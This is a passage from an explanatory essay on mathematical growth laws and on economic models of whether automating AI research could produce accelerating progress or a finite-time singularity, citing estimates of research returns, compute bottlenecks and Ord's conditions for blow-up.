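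The main curve follows the growth law dA/dt = cA^p, with p unrestricted. In all six series, p was statistically significantly above 1, so doubling times had been shrinking and a plain exponential didn't fit. Taken literally, each curve reaches infinity at some date, but the dates were far too uncertain to be useful.

Nagy and colleagues then tried two exponentials joined at a corner, with the date of the corner fitted to the data. This also fit every series better than a single exponential. On a score that penalises extra constants, it did slightly better than the hyperbola in five series out of six, and Kurzweil's double exponential came a close third. They judged the differences too small to rank the three. So information technology improved faster than exponentially over more than a century, and a smoothly accelerating curve fits its record about as well as a single change of pace does.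 The economist William Nordhaus reported a major break in the speed of computing around the Second World War. Nagy and colleagues do not treat their own corners as revolutions, and they warn that anyone who allows two trends has no reason to rule out a third.

This seems to conflict with work that finds exponentials nearly everywhere. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies. The rates differ enormously. Coal costs about what it did in 1890 after inflation, and electricity from nuclear power became two or three times as expensive. A watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars. Farmer and Lafond used the same simple model for every technology:

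log(cost this year) = log(cost last year) + μ + random shock

Here μ is the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost, which is negative if the technology gets cheaper. Shocks have lasting effects in this model, unlike in a line fitted to all the data. If a shortage doubles the price of a component, the forecast starts from the higher price and doesn't assume a return to the old line.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making forecasts from past dates, using only the data available then, and comparing them with what happened. The errors grew with the length of the forecast as the model predicts, and after rescaling they followed the same distribution for many different technologies. Several clear breaks in trend increased the errors, but they weren't large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Using data from all 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about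 5% that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

The two findings are compatible because they cover different periods. Many of the cost series have only 15 or 20 data points. If a growth rate rises by 2% of its own value each year, it increases by about a third in 15 years, which noise can easily hide, but more than sevenfold in a century. Farmer and Lafond accept that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for periods of fifty years or less.

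In their model, chance alone can also easily make a trend appear to change. Suppose a cost falls by 10% in an average year, with shocks of about ten percentage points either way. The average over a decade will then vary by about three points. Two neighbouring decades will differ by six points or more nearly one time in five without any change in the underlying rate, so a fall of 8% a year in one decade and 14% a year in the next may not be a real acceleration.

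A trend may also bend because of the choice of horizontal axis. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage whenever the total number of units ever made doubles. If that total doubles every five years and then starts doubling every two and a half, cost falls twice as fast per year but at the same rate per doubling. A bend in a yearly trend can therefore reflect a change in production rather than in how people learn. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2012) compared several such laws and found that Moore's and Wright's predicted about equally well.

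### Bends in AI trends

Recent AI trends bend upwards on two widely used measures. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many models on many tests into a Capabilities Index. As with chess ratings, only the differences between scores are meaningful. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* compares the slope of the best score before and after a break, which it places in April 2024. The best score rose by roughly 8 points a year before the break and about 15 points a year from then until the data ended in December 2025, a 90% increase in pace. A later Epoch estimate, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster pace has lasted but hasn't clearly increased again.

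This kind of fit gives a break date even if the pace rose gradually, so April 2024, like Nagy's corners, may not mark a sudden event. One plausible cause of the faster pace is reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known one in September 2024, several months after Epoch's date.

To measure how long a task AI can handle, METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, then finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, the rate at which this horizon has grown depends heavily on where the trend begins:

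| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The periods overlap, so the table understates the change. The trend since 2019 includes the fast recent years, so the pace before 2024 must have been slower than 196 days per doubling. But the shortest period has the fewest models, so the figure of 89 days may not hold. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, based on the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. METR's correction in March 2026 lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, only about a third of a doubling.

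The more serious problem is the limited range of METR's measurements. METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. If the trend bent again beyond that point, in either direction, METR couldn't detect it with these tasks.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

An overall index can rise smoothly while individual abilities appear abruptly. Jason Wei and colleagues argued that this happens with language models in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict it. For instance, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems, but the version with 13 billion parameters did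 much better. The researchers found similar patterns on dozens of tasks and compared them to phase transitions in physics.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the way a task is scored often creates the jump. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability q, and one mistake ruins the answer. The chance of completing the task is then q^10. The last column below gives the number of steps the model can complete half the time, a simple version of METR's horizon.

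| Chance of getting each step right (q) | Chance of completing ten steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 13.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 693 |

If q is the chance of getting each step right, raising q from 0.5 to 0.8 takes success on a ten-step task from about 0.1% to 11%, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 takes success from 11% to 60%. Schaeffer and his co-authors found that over 92% of the claimed cases of sudden gains in a large collection of tests used one of two scoring rules, which gave credit only for matching the right answer exactly or for choosing the right option. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, GPT-3's improvement became smooth. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly just by scoring them all-or-nothing.

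Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledged that exact matching can hide gradual gains, but noted that jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where a model doesn't have to get a long series of steps right. Later work supports each side on some tasks. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predict text rather than by size. On several tests, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain value, even when the scoring was continuous, so the choice of score can't fully explain the jumps on those tests.

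Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offered a different explanation for sudden jumps in ability. They trained models of the same size many times from different random starting points. On some tasks the models fell into two groups, those that had learned the skill and those that hadn't, with few in between. The proportion that had learned it rose gradually with size. Developers usually train a large model only once, so in a series with one model of each size, the size at which performance jumps may depend partly on luck. The jump reflects a real difference in ability between models, but there is no particular size at which it must happen.

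The ten-step example assumes that q stays the same throughout a task. Akshit Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this by giving models the plan and all the facts they needed, so that only the execution could go wrong. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Part of the reason was that models made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were in front of them, and larger models suffered from this too, though models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it. The same study makes the point in the last column of the table, that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. An improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 would look negligible on a test of single steps, yet it makes the horizon ten times as long. (The horizon would reach infinity if q reached 1.)

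### How the choice of scale changes the curve

Chess shows how one steady improvement can produce three different curves. The ratings of the best programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that, according to Grace, a point just four years ahead of the trend in 2008 catches the eye. Suppose a program starts 400 Elo points below the world champion (odds of ten to one against it), gains 50 points a year, and the champion doesn't improve:

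| Year | Rating compared with the champion | Points won for each point lost | Expected share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 16 | +400 | 10 | 91% |
| 24 | +800 | 100 | 99% |

The program's rating rises by 50 points every year, which makes a straight line, while its odds grow exponentially and its share of the points follows an S-curve. Someone who follows only match results sees the program go from hopeless to dominant in sixteen years and then almost stop improving, although its rating keeps rising at the same rate.

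Some features of a curve survive a change of scale. If B is a power of A, so that B = A^m with m above zero, then the growth exponent of B is

1 + (p − 1)/m

Raising a quantity to a positive power keeps exponential growth exponential and hyperbolic growth hyperbolic, with the singularity on the same date. If the quantity x grows as dx/dt ∝ x^p, an exponential has p = 1 and keeps it, while squaring a quantity with p = 2 gives p = 1.5, as with population and world product. Taking a logarithm changes the shape more, turning an exponential into a straight line. Whether AI is improving linearly or exponentially therefore depends on the scale chosen, and the choice isn't obvious. Ord notes that researchers don't agree on what intelligence is, so they measure the share of test questions that a system gets right instead.

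A sudden corner in a curve is harder to remove by changing the scale than a gradual bend. If the slope suddenly doubles at some date, it doubles at that date on every smooth scale, whether the axis shows ratings, odds or logarithms. Only a scale with a corner at exactly that level could straighten the curve. A jump also remains, though its size in years may change, as it did for the Great Eastern. An abrupt corner would therefore be better evidence of a threshold than any amount of smooth curvature. Recognising one requires many accurate points close together, which neither the record of early computers nor the handful of leading AI models released each year provides.

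When a practical effect depends on a particular scale, the choice of scale is no longer arbitrary. The odds decide a bet on a chess match, the weight of a bomb decides how many aircraft must carry it, and the range of an aeroplane decides whether it reaches Ireland. Partial credit is a sensible way to forecast how a model's arithmetic will improve, but a bank can't use a payment with one wrong digit. For an employer who wants to hand over a ten-step job without checking it, the relevant change is the rise in the success rate for the whole job from 11% to 60%, however smoothly the individual steps improved.

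## The returns threshold in models of automated research

A growth law could change abruptly if AI systems took over research from people. People still direct most AI research, and their numbers depend only loosely on how good the latest AI is. If AI systems did all of it, every improvement in AI would provide more or better researchers. Economists have adapted a standard equation to work out whether progress would then accelerate or fade. The answer depends on the returns to research, r, which plays much the same role as the multiplication factor in a chain reaction.

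### Jones's equation

In 1995 Charles Jones, the economist who suggested population growth as the source of steady economic growth, described the production of ideas with the equation

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

The growth rate of technology is δL^λ A^(−β), where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work, which economists call stepping on toes. If λ is 0.5, doubling the growth rate takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same team achieves half the growth rate once A has quadrupled.

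With a fixed number of researchers, this is the general power law with p = 1 − β, so the growth rate falls towards zero. Steady growth requires L^λ to rise as fast as A^β. If the number of researchers grows by n per cent a year, technology's growth rate settles at λ/β times n, or rn, per cent a year. For example, if r is 2 and n is 3, it settles at 6% a year.

### AI as the workforce

Now suppose AI can do everything a researcher does. The supply of labour becomes

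L = CA

where C is computing power and A is the efficiency of the AI, or how many researchers' worth of work each unit of computing power can do. Ord notes that Ray Solomonoff made the same move in 1985, and Hans Moravec in 1999, in models of AI speeding up Moore's law. With C fixed, substituting it into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth exponent is now p = 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 when λ is greater than β, which is the same as r = λ/β being greater than 1. (Ord writes r for the exponent itself, but most of this literature reserves the letter for the ratio.)

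*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the threshold with AIs that write research papers. At first, one AI writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same computers can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings last 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months. If those two take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months and just over one month, and infinitely many fit into eight months if the pattern continues. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

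In this example, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. It is 0.63 if the number of papers triples each time efficiency doubles, and 1.71 if the number rises by half.

The threshold is therefore a value of r and doesn't depend on the size of A. If r is 0.9, progress fades whether A is 10 or 10 million, and if r is 1.1, it accelerates at both sizes by the same rule. A larger C multiplies the pace by a constant but leaves r unchanged, so a company whose returns are too low can't reach the threshold just by buying more computers. Fermi's pile was different, because each added layer of uranium and graphite raised the multiplication factor.

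Automation changes the growth law. The growth exponent is 1 − β with a constant human workforce and 1 − β + λ with an AI workforce. AI probably has to reach some level of ability before it can replace researchers, but that level only determines when the feedback loop starts, and growth after that depends on r.

Progress below the threshold can still be fast. Eth and Davidson suppose that efficiency first doubles in a month, because automation has just added the equivalent of millions of researchers. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet AI becomes about 30 times as efficient within ten months. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would take about 81 days in total. Although r is unlikely to be exactly 1 by chance, they suggest that growth might stay exponential if people restricted research when it seemed too fast and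 lifted the restrictions when it seemed too slow, as governments did with lockdowns during the COVID pandemic.

### Estimates from human research

Nobody can yet observe fully automated AI research, so estimates of r come from human research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual inference that if algorithms have improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown, the returns are high enough for an automated loop to accelerate. Eth and Davidson apply this to algorithms in general. Efficiency on large problems improved by a median of 28% a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. They advise treating this figure with particular caution.

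More careful estimates use data from one field at a time. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made the estimates for language models and computer vision in 2025, and Epoch AI made the others that Eth and Davidson report. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives ranges for three of the fields.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
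| Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by data needed | 1.6 | – |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Programs that solve logical constraints | 3.5 | – |

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across three fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. The growth exponent p is also 1.39, but only because β is close to 1. In general, p − 1 = β(r − 1).

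With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, their figure for recent software progress, and calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. In the same equation, the rate of progress becomes infinite roughly two months later. They regard this as impossible because some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

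The estimated λ of 1.40 is hard to accept. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas λ in Jones's equation is normally at most 1 because extra researchers get in one another's way. The estimate may include the effect of something else that grew along with the workforce, such as computing power. The value of λ matters even if r is right, because r determines whether progress accelerates, while λ − β determines how quickly. The table uses an r of 1.39 and a first doubling time of 4.5 months throughout.

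| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 91% | 44 months |

The data have other weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the different authors who publish in a field, which misses helpful work in neighbouring fields. Most estimates also track how much computing power it takes to train an AI to a given standard, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much it takes to run each one. More efficient training can produce a more capable AI rather than more researchers, and Chan and colleagues question the assumption that doubling training efficiency is worth twice as many researchers. That assumption could overstate or understate the value of more efficient training, since even a very large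 number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

The 90% intervals for computer vision and one other field extend below 1, and the other field's interval reaches 0.38. The published estimates also aren't independent, because a small group of researchers produced them from overlapping data. Eth and Davidson are two of the 22 co-authors on Chan and colleagues' paper, which cites Ho and Whitfill's results. The estimates make acceleration after full automation plausible, but they can't show that r is above 1.

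### Computing power and experiments

All these estimates come from years in which researchers had more and more computing power. The models hold computing power fixed, so some of the progress they attribute to research may have depended on bigger computers. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old AI designs with and without particular innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scales contributed a factor of about 2,700. The remaining factor of 2.6 amounts to about 9% a year. Research staff at leading AI companies have recently been more than doubling each year, so counting only that factor would put r near 0.1. This is probably too low, because researchers with a large fixed stock of computers may still have many discoveries to make at that scale, but it shows that estimates of r depend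 heavily on how much researchers could have discovered without more hardware.

Researchers also need computers for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity is low when research needs both in nearly fixed proportions. If the two start with equal importance, a thousandfold increase in labour alone would not quite double research output at an elasticity of 0.5, but would raise it about 266-fold at an elasticity of 2.

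Whitfill and Wu's estimates range from almost fixed proportions to easy substitution, depending on how they model experiments. With better algorithms, a given kind of experiment needs less computing power, so a fixed stock of computers can run more of them. But if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best current training run, this gain disappears. A company that gets more out of its computers will train a more ambitious model, so its experiments must grow too, and the number of useful ones it can run stays the same. Chan and colleagues conclude that in this case, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion.

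Eth and Davidson doubt that experiments must be so large. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could also catch bugs before an experiment began, stop it as soon as the result was clear and concentrate on methods that need little computing power, such as better prompts. Even so, Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2 to account for fixed hardware. The higher range included allowances for new capabilities and improvements made after training. The final range runs from half the threshold to twice the threshold.

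Hardware may not stay fixed for long, because AI could help design and build it. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The two hardware loops seem more likely to sustain acceleration, but each cycle takes longer.

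### Networks of loops and partial automation

Feedback loops that would each fade alone can accelerate when they reinforce one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one doubling of software quality leads to enough research to produce another 0.7 doublings of software quality and 0.4 of chip quality, and vice versa. Progress in either field alone would fade, because 0.7 is less than 1. But if both double together, each field then gains another 1.1 doublings (0.7 + 0.4), so progress accelerates. Someone who studied only software would conclude that progress was still well below the threshold.

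*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which discoveries in one research sector help others and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of tasks elsewhere produces a singularity within six years.

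This result makes the share of automated tasks a threshold in its own right. The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a single loop. Suppose AI does a fraction s of research tasks, people do the rest, and output depends on the two in the form economists call Cobb–Douglas:

research input = H^(1−s) (CA)^s

Here H is the number of human researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation with H and C fixed gives p = 1 + sλ − β, so progress accelerates when s is greater than 1/r. With r at 1.39, AI must do more than 72% of the tasks. With r at 1.9 the threshold is 53%, and with r at 0.8 even full automation isn't enough. If r is 1.39, raising s from 71% to 73% would cross the threshold, but progress would barely change at first.

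*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the four economists' summary of their model in World Commerce Review, puts the threshold for fully explosive growth at 13% of tasks. The figure is so low partly because the model uses the Cobb–Douglas form, in which abundant work on some tasks can always make up for scarce work on others. If a project can't proceed without a task that only people can do, adding AI workers helps less and less, and growth gradually slows. The economists think such bottlenecks are important, but they also find that automation can overcome them if it reaches new tasks quickly enough. Acceleration then depends on how fast the automated share rises, and no fixed share guarantees it.

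### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli works out this condition for AI research. He objects that in the usual model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates efficiency, how much work each unit of computing power does on automated tasks, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do. In this model, people always do some tasks, but their share keeps shrinking.

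Efficiency and capability each have their own returns to research, and the smaller of the two eventually determines the pace of progress. If efficiency improves but capability doesn't, the tasks that people still do limit research output. In Tadepalli's baseline case, with half the tasks automated, even unlimited computing power could raise output only about sixfold above what people would achieve alone. With 90% automated, the limit is about 370-fold. If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, a fixed stock of computers has to cover more and more tasks, and total AI labour doesn't grow.

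Tadepalli estimates the returns on efficiency at 1.07 by dividing its growth, 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, by the growth of research staff, 0.86 on the same scale. For capability, he uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. The distribution of task lengths in METR's tests implies that each time this length doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the remaining human work. He attributes 46% of the growth in task length to software and the rest to computing power. The returns on capability come to 3.45, so efficiency is the likely constraint.

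To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of the inputs from plausible ranges:

| Which returns were above 1 | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both, so progress accelerates | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose and on weak historical data. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the draws, which he considers a firmer result. But the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which biases it towards acceleration. It also treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any human as merely more efficient at that task, which biases it the other way.

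Returns of 1.07 would accelerate progress very slightly. If his long-run formula applied from the start, cumulative research would have to grow about 20,000-fold before the pace of progress doubled. Starting from the recent pace, that would take at least eight years. Chan and colleagues' much faster result comes from returns well above the threshold.

### Whether the returns stay constant

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion have not justified the growth they assume. He points out that a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, keeping Moore's law going took an eighteenfold increase in research effort. Thorstad expects automated researchers to meet the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems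 rather than from the researchers.

The models already include that difficulty as β, so its existence doesn't show that r is below 1. His example of Moore's law suggests that r is above 1. An eighteenfold increase in effort is about 4.2 doublings. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled more than 21 times over the same period, which implies an r of about 5. Eth and Davidson report historical estimates of about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for the processors that AI uses. These estimates include spending on equipment as well as labour, so the returns to labour alone would be lower.

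Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess ratings and in measures of weather prediction. But a linear gain in chess ratings is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. The relevant scale here is how much research an AI can do, which neither chess ratings nor weather forecasts measure.

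His more damaging argument is that fast growth at one point in history doesn't show that growth will stay that fast while AI improves by many orders of magnitude. Published estimates of r come from a few decades of data at most, and the models extend them to conditions nobody has seen. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested these equations mainly against growth of a few per cent a year. If a thousand times as many researchers can't work usefully in parallel, λ will fall as the workforce grows, and r will fall with it.

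A gradual fall in r would make a large difference. If λ is 1 and r starts at 1.4 and drops by 0.05 with each doubling of efficiency, r reaches 1 after eight doublings. AI is then 256 times as efficient as at the start, but progress is only 2.7 times as fast, and it slows as r falls below 1. If r had stayed at 1.4, progress would have been almost five times as fast by the same point and still accelerating.

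A falling r also means the model is no longer self-similar, because growth stops accelerating at a particular efficiency, where r reaches 1. Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall to zero at the physical limits of fixed hardware. They doubt that this limit lies just above human ability, since humans are presumably only the first species on Earth able to do science, not the best possible. They also expect the first AIs able to do research to need far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which would leave plenty of room for improvement. These are reasons to think the limit may be distant, but they don't show how quickly r will fall on the way there.

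The model also assumes a power law, though the existence of a threshold doesn't depend entirely on that assumption. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, prove that growth reaches a singularity if it always stays at or above some power law with p greater than 1. Ord's more basic reservation is that a model with L = CA describes an increase in AI labour but no increase in intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because an AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

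### How close current systems are

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, examines whether the loop could sustain itself now that companies use AI heavily in their research. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the nine explain that they wanted to know whether the rapid progress of the past five years was about to accelerate. Their condition for a self-sustaining loop is that AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in human labour, training computing power or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues, citing the analysis, report that the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached that threshold but newer systems are probably getting close.

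The simple condition for partial automation also implies that the threshold is still ahead. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 AI carried out 26% of the company's research and development with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March. The company calculates these shares by rating how automated each of 378 categories of task is and weighting the categories by staff time. If s is 26%, the loop would accelerate by itself only if r were above 3.8, about twice the central estimate for language models. The comparison is rough, because AI also speeds up work that people still lead, and tasks that resist automation may delay the rest.

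A better answer would require figures that AI companies mostly do not publish. Chan and colleagues want to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of his model's uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Estimates of that rate differ by a factor of more than ten.

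## How the length of the feedback loop limits acceleration

Models of automated research usually assume that an improvement in AI speeds up research immediately, although in practice somebody must first train a new model or make a new chip. They also assume a power law, under which any growth exponent above 1 leads to a finite-time singularity. Ord drops both assumptions and finds that a singularity is much harder to reach than faster-than-exponential growth.

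### When growth reaches infinity

Let the growth law be dA/dt = f(A), where f can be almost any function. A small gain dA then takes a time dA/f(A), and the whole climb from the starting size A₀ to infinity takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this total is finite and f(A) is positive for every A from the starting value up, A reaches infinity at t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. With f(A) = 0.03A² and a starting value of 1, the integral is 33.3 years, the date in the original worked example. With f(A) = 0.03A, the integral is infinite because each doubling of A takes 23.1 years.

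Super-exponential growth requires only that the growth rate, f(A)/A, rise without limit. The law f(A) = kA log A meets this condition, but not the stricter one for A to become infinite in finite time. If A starts at 2 and initially grows by 3% a year, the first doubling takes 16 years, the second 9.4, the tenth 2.2 and the hundredth 84 days. The doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a series whose sum has no limit, so A stays finite at every date. Ten doublings take 55 years, a hundred take 107 and a thousand take 160.

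The roboticist Hans Moravec had come across this gap in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), which models computers that speed up their own improvement. He first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. This gives an ordinary Moore's law when people add knowledge at a steady pace, but a singularity when computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed. Moravec thought the assumption too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. When he instead made speed proportional to knowledge, growth became exponential. The singularity returned when he let the number of computers grow with knowledge too, so that total computing power rose with the square of knowledge.

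Four years later, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, examined cases between the two. Adding a logarithmic factor produced very fast growth without a singularity, but the singularity returned when the logarithm was squared.

It is uncertain whether any real process follows A log A. Sandberg quotes Kurzweil's argument that the internet's value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users, n, which makes its total value proportional to n log n. Ord makes a similar argument about AI researchers who each benefit slightly from having more colleagues, but he concedes that duplicated work or harder problems could easily push growth out of this narrow range. Kurzweil's other reason for preferring this law, that infinite information seems impossible, is weaker.

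Growth can also reach a singularity without following a hyperbola. A hundredth of a year before the singularity, A is 100 under dA/dt = A², the hyperbolic case. Under dA/dt = e^A it is only 4.6, because nearly all the growth comes at the very end. Under dA/dt = A(log A)², A already has 44 digits.

### Growth in rounds

When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the sound has to cross the room before the next increase can begin. Ord calculates that at a distance of 30 metres, the volume would rise in steps of about a tenth of a second. People hardly notice such short steps, so a continuous equation describes the growth well enough. The steps in AI research can last months or years.

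If A_n is the level after n rounds, growth in rounds follows

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

Suppose f(A) = A², A starts at 1, and each round lasts one year. A becomes infinite after one year in the continuous equation, but only reaches 2 in that time when growth happens in rounds.

| Year | A at the end of the year | Growth during the year | Average doubling time in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2-fold | 12 months |
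| 2 | 6 | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| 3 | 42 | 7-fold | 4.3 months |
| 4 | 1,806 | 43-fold | 2.2 months |
| 5 | 3,263,442 | 1,807-fold | 1.1 months |
| 6 | About 10.7 trillion | 3.3 million-fold | 17 days |

Growth of this kind is super-exponential, but it has no singularity. The generation time, which is the time needed to go once around the loop, stays at 12 months, so only a finite number of rounds fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount. A forecaster could easily mistake the repeatedly halving doubling times in the last column for a hyperbola close to its end. On a hyperbola with p = 2, the doubling time halves with every doubling, while here it halves about once a year, however many doublings the year contains.

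Research teams don't work in such neat rounds, and new projects start before old ones finish. Ord therefore also considers a continuous version, in which the current rate of progress depends on the level of A one generation time, T, earlier. Progress over the next stretch of length T depends only on levels that A has already reached, which are finite, so A is still finite when the stretch ends. The same reasoning applies to every later stretch, so A still can't become infinite in a finite time.

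A singularity therefore requires the generation time itself to shrink towards zero. Ord's theorem gives the exact condition. If T_n is the length of the nth round and ΔA_n is the gain it brings, A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

- the sum of all the T_n is finite, and
- the sum of all the ΔA_n is infinite.

He calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the philosopher whose runner must complete infinitely many steps in a finite time. Meeting one requirement can't make up for failing the other. If the rounds last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, their sum is infinite, so there is no singularity even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 years, the sum is finite, about 101 years, and even gains of only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on produce a singularity.

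That second loop also shows how little we can infer from the theorem about growth that anyone would experience. After a century, seven months before reaching infinity, A would have gained only about 500. The loop with fixed one-year rounds passes ten trillion in six years but never has a singularity. Ord acknowledges that his categories describe behaviour at infinity and can only hope that they remain natural in a finite world, but they don't for these two loops.

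### Solomonoff's doublings and the wait for a chip

Forty years ago, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a feedback loop with a shrinking generation time. In Ord's simplified version, computers do all the research needed to make computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The computers then do research twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes half a year. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would be complete by the end of the fourth year.

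*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) presents the original model, which starts with the human community of computer scientists and adds machines that can do the same work. The price of computing halves every four years if the community stays the same size, and proportionally faster as spending on machines enlarges it. If one year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the entire human community, the equations reach infinity after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of the spending it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5, so cutting the budget by 99% makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations were breaking down, but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold within 11 years was very likely.

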